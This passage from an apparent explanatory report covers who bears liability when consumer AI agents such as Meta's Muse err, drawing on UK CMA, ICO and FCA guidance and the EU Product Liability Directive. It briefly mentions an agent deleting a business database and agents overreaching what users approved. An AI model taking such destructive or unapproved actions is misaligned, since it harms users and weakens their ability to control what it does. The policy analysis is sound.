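The terms also contain a promise users can rely on. Media Drum World, citing WIRED, reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, had Meta commit to "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. This standard does not make Meta pay for every mistake. A user would probably have to show that Meta had been careless, for example by releasing an agent that it knew often confused dates.

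According to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*, Meta says Muse cannot make a purchase or send an email without the user's approval, and that a separate "security agent" checks Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted. These checks may prevent mistakes, and they would also help Meta show that it had taken care. As Media Drum World notes, a user who approves a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake was someone else's.

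Even when the user has a good claim, €300 is rarely worth a lawsuit. A company can therefore expect to refund the customers who complain most persistently and hear nothing from many others. Regulators can change the company's incentives more easily than individual customers can, because regulators can act on a pattern of small losses.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker can't exclude its liability in the terms of service. But the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

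| Loss caused by a defective agent | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| €300 for a hotel in the wrong month | No, a purely financial loss |
| Deleted family photos | Yes, as destroyed private data |
| A deleted business database, like Lemkin's | No, data used for professional purposes |
| A leaked passport number | No, not for the loss of privacy alone |
| Any damage by free, open-source software | No, if nobody supplies it commercially |

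Most consumer errors described earlier, such as a wrong booking or an email to the wrong person, cause losses of money or privacy, so the Directive would not help. It could matter for agents that manage files, or if a mistake like the wrong date on a medication reminder in OpenAI's early test made somebody ill.

Where the Directive does apply, its introductory text makes clear that a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. A notice under the chat window that the agent can make mistakes would therefore not protect the company. However, a court may reduce the compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the damage, and a company could argue that approving the deletion of a photo folder was such a fault. The user could answer that the prompt did not show what the folder contained.

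Companies also remain responsible for defects that their updates introduce. If an update removed a confirmation and the agent then deleted private data more often, a user could argue that the update made the product defective.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, but this duty would rarely apply to a shopping or travel agent. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The EU has postponed the duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

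### British regulators and personal agents

The CMA's March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, makes a business responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, but the laws behind it are.

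If a British shop's customer service agent wrongly cancels a $300 order, the shop is responsible, while the agent's maker stands to lose only a $0.99 fee. The shop therefore has a reason to demand better checks from the maker. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses to have people regularly check the agent's decisions. The company's own staff do this checking, and the customer doesn't have to approve anything.

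The March guidance doesn't directly settle the separate case of a personal agent that misreads its user's request. It does give a similar example of a deal comparison service, whose results should match what the customer asked for. The CMA (2026) confirmed in a statement on the day Muse launched that consumer law also applies to personal agents. Companies must not mislead users about what the product does, and their terms must be fair.

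British regulators expect to be involved when such products change. In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, four regulators, including the CMA and the FCA, asked companies to assess both the launch version of an agent and later changes to it against the legal requirements. The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that an update that reduces human oversight can alter the legal analysis even if the product's purpose stays the same. A company that changed its British default from manual approval to automated review might therefore have to assess the product again.

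Regulators' power to test products before launch is weaker. The FCA's head of innovation said Meta had declined a suggestion to test Muse in the regulator's controlled trial programme and had only told the FCA of its plans the month before, according to a WIRED report relayed by Media Drum World. Meta said it had "engaged constructively" with regulators. It did agree to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law.

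The ICO and the CMA also published advice for users. Infobae's *El regulador de datos del Reino Unido advirtió a las empresas* (2026) reports that their recommendations include checking how much the agent can do without approval, starting with the most limited mode, finding out whether a permission is permanent, and returning to the settings from time to time. The advice is sensible, but few people are likely to follow all of it, and Yan's participants often approved overreach even after setting rules in advance.

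Malcolm (2026), writing for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, warned that it would act against organisations that rush products to market without meaningful user controls. The ICO's guidance on agents, due in spring 2027, could define what "meaningful" requires. A control that users can find but rarely use well might formally qualify as meaningful without protecting many people.

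### Useful checks, or evidence against the user?

Under the rules on contracts and payments, a company's liability depends mostly on whether it can show that the user had a chance to stop the action, and much less on whether a typical user would have noticed the problem. A company can therefore benefit from a prompt that catches very few errors, because the prompt lowers the company's share of the harm (*s* in the earlier formula) even if the harm stays the same.

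If the law assigned each loss to whoever last allowed the action, the company would bear none of the losses in Yan's standing-rules group, even though that design protected people worst. Users would bear the loss in about 90% of cases because they had approved a prompt, and in the rest because of rules they had written themselves.

This is also a reason to doubt that more liability would always lead companies to add the useful prompts that are missing. If a company has to pay for unapproved purchases but not for approved ones, its cheapest response is to ask about every purchase in a few words. A fuller screen that shows the user's original request beside the booking would catch more errors, but it takes longer to read and gives the company no better proof of consent. The company might add it only if it also had to pay for some mistakes that users approved.

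Prompts that a company adds to protect itself can still help users. A plain payment prompt before the order went through would probably have saved Fowler from paying $31 for eggs, because the price alone was a sign that something was wrong. The prompt would help much less with a hotel booked for the wrong month at a normal price.

The standard of reasonable skill and care gives a court more room to consider how well a check works. The court could ask whether a careful company would rely on a prompt knowing that most people approve it without noticing the danger. Anthropic, for example, has used its testers' poor results to argue for automated review. A developer that knows of such results would find it awkward to argue later that the user's approval made the user wholly responsible. That argument would be stronger for a clear payment prompt than for a coding command, since Anthropic tested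 only coding commands.

Companies also have reasons beyond the law to add useful checks. Replit made its changes after a customer complained publicly. In one survey cited in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. The true figure is probably lower, because people often say they will leave a service and then stay. Even so, a company won't win a customer back by proving that they approved a bad booking.
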